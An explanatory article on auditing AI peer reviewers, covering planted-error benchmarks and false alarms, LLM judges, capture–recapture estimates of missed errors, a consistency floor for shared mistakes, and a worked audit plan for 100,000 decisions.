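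Seven in 100 errors escaped all eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard, compared with the roughly 1 in 6,500 expected if the systems had missed errors independently. The misses were therefore correlated, although Litvak considers the models' errors surprisingly uncorrelated because pooling the models helped so much. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, which makes shared misses more likely, and omissions may be hard for any reviewer to catch.

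The benchmark did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, but at least 441 of its 512 comments were about something else, and nobody checked whether those were right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, so part of their advantage may come from objecting more readily.

### Altered and clean copies in two fields

The second benchmark, from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. It used 15 recent papers from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones, for a total of 45 altered copies per field. Every altered copy contained four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency between sections. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant. One blatant error changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in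 the abstract, while the table still listed 14.

An LLM proposed each change, and a program checked that it altered exactly one passage and that the document still compiled. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 changes instead of 360. Twelve systems then reviewed the papers, including the researchers' own, Skepthical, which runs code, uses computer algebra and opens the cited papers.

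The table shows some of the results, along with a 471-word prompt that the researchers tested separately. The false-alarm rate is the share of criticisms of clean copies that the judges considered clearly wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | False alarms, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
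| GPT-5.5, 27-word prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, 471-word prompt | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 5,946-word prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 27-word prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 5,946-word prompt | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27-word prompt | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |

The 471-word prompt, which named the four kinds of error in the test, helped GPT-5.5 find more errors than the shortest prompt did, but it also doubled the false alarm rate. An organization therefore has to test the exact model and instructions it uses, because the same model can perform quite differently with different instructions. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model, found fewer than 2% of the errors in each field despite being trained on about 79,000 conference reviews.

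Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics. Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, whereas Skepthical's design forces it to open them.

The false alarm rates describe criticisms rather than decisions about papers, so they are not false rejection rates. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges considered only three of them clearly wrong. "Clean" means that nobody had planted an error, so these papers could still have faults of their own.

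### When machines also mark the test

Both benchmarks relied on LLMs to grade the reviews. Litvak used one LLM and spot-checked its decisions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took the majority verdict. If the judges share the reviewers' misunderstandings, they could give credit to mistaken reviews.

This danger is small when the judges decide whether a review found a planted error, because they have a record of the error and only need to compare it with the review. All three judges agreed in 93.5% of cases, and they did not favour reviewers from their own companies. One researcher marked all the reviews of one randomly chosen paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

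Those five mistakes came from 91 cases that the researcher counted as misses, so the judges wrongly credited about 5.5% of misses on that paper. One paper is too little evidence for a precise correction, but if the judges erred at the same rate everywhere, the Rogan–Gladen formula would lower Skepthical's 70.6% to about 69% and Gemini's 11.9% to about 7%. Lenient marking raises the scores of weak reviewers most, because they have more misses that can be wrongly credited.

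Marking false alarms is harder because the judges have no record to consult and must decide for themselves whether a criticism is right. For general criticisms, the correlation between two judges' verdicts was 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 or more when they looked for planted errors. The detection rates are therefore much better supported than the false alarm rates, though the researchers did not compare any of the verdicts with a person's.

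People can do the harder half of the marking, which is judging whether reported errors are real. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors to measure how many their AI checker missed. To measure false alarms, they checked all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published papers themselves.

### Why planted errors can mislead

The oldest objection to planting errors is that they are too easy to find. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in software to estimate how many real ones it contained. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 40 real ones. If they find real errors at the same rate, the program had 50 real errors and 10 remain. If they find real errors at only half that rate, it had 100 and 60 remain. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) recount in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that later researchers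 rejected the method for this reason.

Recent evidence supports the objection for AI reviewers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that an LLM had planted. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports a substantial gap between GPT-5.4's results on artificial errors and on 147 real errors from published corrections.

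Planted errors can look natural without being representative of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work. Yet two kinds of fault made up more than two thirds of the AI's errors, while real students' mistakes were messier and more varied.

How hard planted errors are to find also depends on which model writes them. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 planted errors, those written by GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This complicates the comparison between fields in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine-learning ones. The higher detection rates in machine learning could come partly from easier errors.

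An organization can bring its mix of planted errors closer to the real mix by copying errors that its re-examiners have confirmed in past submissions. But the test still leaves out errors that nobody has noticed.

Reviewers may also recognize a test, since ten errors in one paper look suspicious and even four are unusual. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found no sign that a blatant error distracted reviewers from a subtle one nearby, but every altered copy had four errors, so the researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers would behave differently with only one error. It is safer to plant one error per submission and send the altered copy through the normal queue. Somebody must then keep a list of the altered submissions and withdraw them before they take effect, or the test will put unsound work into use.

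Finally, if submitters and developers learn which errors the organization plants, submitters can concentrate on avoiding those errors and developers can train reviewers to catch them. Scores would improve while other errors still passed review. Litvak expects that publishing his benchmark will end its usefulness, but thinks others can easily repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

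Capture–recapture doesn't require planting errors to estimate how many two reviewers missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. In a review, the first reviewer "marks" errors by finding them.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors and the second, working separately, finds 50, with 40 in common.

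| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 50 | Unknown | *N* |

The first reviewer found 40 of the second reviewer's 50 errors, or 80%. If the reviewers' detections are independent, the first reviewer should also have found about 80% of all *N* errors. Writing *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts and *m* for the overlap gives

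*m*/*n*₂ = *n*₁/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so 5 remain unseen.

If the document contains 100 errors, 30 remain unseen, six times the estimate. This could easily happen. For example, both reviewers might be unable to detect 25 of the errors, and independently find 80% and two thirds of the other 75. They would then find 60 and 50, with 40 in common, as in the table. The formula gives the correct total for the errors these reviewers can find, 75, but leaves out the other 25. Measured over all 100 errors, the correlation between their detections is about 0.41, close to the average error correlation in Kohli's panel of nine LLMs.

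Song's experiment with planted errors, described earlier, shows how large this bias can be with AI reviewers. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Capture–recapture would have estimated 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total, with 17 missed by both models, but they actually both missed 65.

False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If 10 of the first reviewer's 60 errors are not real and the second reviewer didn't report them, they raise *n*₁ but not *m*. The estimate is then 60 × 50 / 40, or 75, when it should be 50 × 50 / 40, or 62.5. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, false entries in the other list divide the estimate by that other list's precision, the share of its entries that are real. Here the precision is 50/60, so the estimate is 1.2 times too high.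 Someone should therefore confirm that the errors are real before counting them, and check which of the two reviewers' comments describe the same error.

Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s. Briand and colleagues tested it on NASA software professionals' inspections of requirements documents with known defects. The method usually underestimated the number of defects, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were typically off by 5 to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found the same tendency to underestimate and proposed correcting it with a factor based on experience.

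A rough estimate can still help someone decide whether to review a document again. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated this decision in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. They found that a version of the estimate for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, led to better choices than the usual practice of never inspecting twice. This formula gives 74.9 in the example.

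Capture–recapture works best with reviewers who check in different ways. In the astrophysics part of *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the correlation between Skepthical's and Claude Code's detections was 0.27 overall but only about 0.04 for numerical errors and for citation errors. For those two kinds, the overlap between their detections would have given nearly the right total number of errors. An organization can plant errors first to find pairs with low correlation and to measure how much capture–recapture underestimates the total for the pair it chooses.

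### Certain errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two reviewers share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask both reviewers about each claim separately. A reviewer who accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger must be wrong about one of them. If both reviewers accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the false agreement rate can't be lower than that.

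Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each pair. Both reviewers accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true claim.

| What both reviewers did | Pairs | Visible without the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false claim and the true one | 6 | Yes |
| Accepted the false claim and rejected the true one | 4 | No |
| Total false agreement | 10 | |

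The floor is 6%, while the actual false agreement rate is 10%. The verdicts alone can't reveal the other four errors because they are consistent. Two reviewers who wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller" give the same verdicts as they would if "larger" were true, so only somebody who knows the answer can tell the difference. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, no method can certify a rate higher than the floor from unlabelled verdicts alone without further assumptions. The verdicts also give a very loose upper limit. If the two reviewers accept at least one claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate could be anything from 6% to 90%.

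Better reviewers can make the floor less useful. A reviewer trained to treat opposites consistently rarely contradicts itself, so its floor approaches zero even if it makes many mistakes. A low floor is therefore no evidence of safety, although a high one does prove there is a problem. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the floor captured 71 to 98% of the false agreement between models' ordinary answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from models that answered "yes" too readily. After a correction for that bias, the floor captured 30 to 78%.

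The two claims in each pair also have to contradict each other. "The drug helps adults" and "the drug helps children" can both be true, so a reviewer that accepts both hasn't made a mistake. Questions in a patent examination often suit the method better. For example, an earlier document either shows a lamp in an umbrella's handle or does not. Writing such a pair is much harder when the question is whether combining two documents would have been obvious.

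### The designs compared

| Design | What it estimates | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-examination | The defect rate, and both error rates if the sample includes refused work | A random sample and careful, blind re-examiners | Mistakes that re-examiners share with the first reviewer |
| AI verdicts corrected by human checks | The same rates, often more precisely | AI verdicts on all cases and human checks on a random sample | Mistakes in the human checks; a poor AI adds no precision |
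| Planted errors | The false acceptance rate for chosen kinds of error, and false alarms | Valid errors, clean copies and a reviewer that can't recognize the test | Planted errors that are easier than real ones or differently mixed |
| Capture–recapture | The number of errors that two reviewers both missed | Two separate reviews, with confirmed and matched errors | Shared blind spots lower the estimate and false alarms raise it |
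| Consistency floor | The minimum rate of false agreement | Pairs of claims of which exactly one is true | Consistent mistakes, and pairs that are not true opposites |

Only designs that start from a random sample of real decisions can estimate the defect rate. The others are most useful for finding out what the re-examiners miss.

### A plan for 100,000 decisions

Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100,000 decisions a year, accepting 80,000 submissions and refusing 20,000. The organization has 1,000 hours of expert time, and re-examining one case takes an hour, so experts can re-examine at most 1% of the decisions. That is far too few to catch most errors but enough to estimate how common they are. The results in this table are invented.

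| Task | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine 160 of the 8,000 accepted cases about which the AI was least confident | 160 | 48 unsound (30%) |
| Re-examine 440 of the other 72,000 accepted cases | 440 | 9 unsound (2%) |
| Re-examine 150 refused cases | 150 | 45 sound (30%) |
| Write and check 200 planted errors, at half an hour each | 100 | The AI accepts 60 |
| Give those 60 to the re-examiners without telling them | 60 | They find 48 (80%) |
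| Have a second expert confirm the 57 defects found in accepted work | About 30 | All confirmed |
| Take a second look at 60 sampled cases that experts cleared but another AI flagged | 60 | 6 more unsound |

The first two rows give the defect rate. Low-confidence cases are a tenth of the accepted work, so the estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.05%, or 4.8%, with a margin of 1.4 points. That is about 3,900 unsound items in use. Scaling up the refused sample gives about 14,000 unsound items that the AI correctly refused, so its false acceptance rate is roughly 3,900/17,900, or 22%.

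However, the experts missed a fifth of the planted errors. The AI had missed all of the planted errors, which makes them a better test of the experts than a general set would be. If the experts miss the same share of real defects in both groups, the defect rate is 4.8%/0.8, or about 6%. With only 60 planted cases, the experts' 80% detection rate has a margin of error of ten points, which by itself puts the corrected defect rate between 5.4% and 6.9%.

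Capture–recapture provides a second estimate of the number of unsound cases in the sample. The other AI flagged 36 of the 57 unsound cases the experts had found, plus 6 they had missed. The formula gives 57 × 42 / 36, or about 67 unsound cases, while the planted errors give 57/0.8, or about 71. Shared blind spots make the first estimate too low, and easy planted errors would make the second too low, so the organization should plan for at least the higher one.

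The planted errors also show where to improve the AI reviewer. Suppose the 200 planted errors were 50 each of wrong figures, reversed conclusions, overstated claims and omissions, and the AI accepted 5, 8, 12 and 35 of them respectively. Omissions are clearly its main weakness. Requiring submitters to complete a checklist of necessary information might fix much of this with little extra work, and a new set of planted omissions would show whether it had.

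A more expensive option is to have people read every low-confidence case before release. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what would remain:

remaining defect rate = original rate × (1 − share of defects caught) / (1 − share of cases read).

In the uncorrected figures, the low-confidence group contains 62% of the defects and 10% of the accepted cases. If people reviewed that group and removed all of its defects, the defect rate among the other accepted cases would still be 4.8% × 0.38/0.9, or about 2%. The review would take 8,000 hours, eight times the audit budget, and leave about 1,500 unsound items in use. Risk scores often work less well than this. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), reading the riskiest 20% of translations would have caught an estimated 40% of the major errors. The audit must therefore keep sampling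 the cases that look safe.

Between annual audits, the organization can run the consistency check each time it updates the AI reviewer. This takes almost no expert time, because a program can create simple opposites by swapping words such as "larger" and "smaller". If the floor rises from 1% to 3%, the reviewer and the second AI share more definite errors than before, and the organization should bring the next human checks forward. If the floor stays at 1%, it should still run those checks on schedule, because the new version may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.
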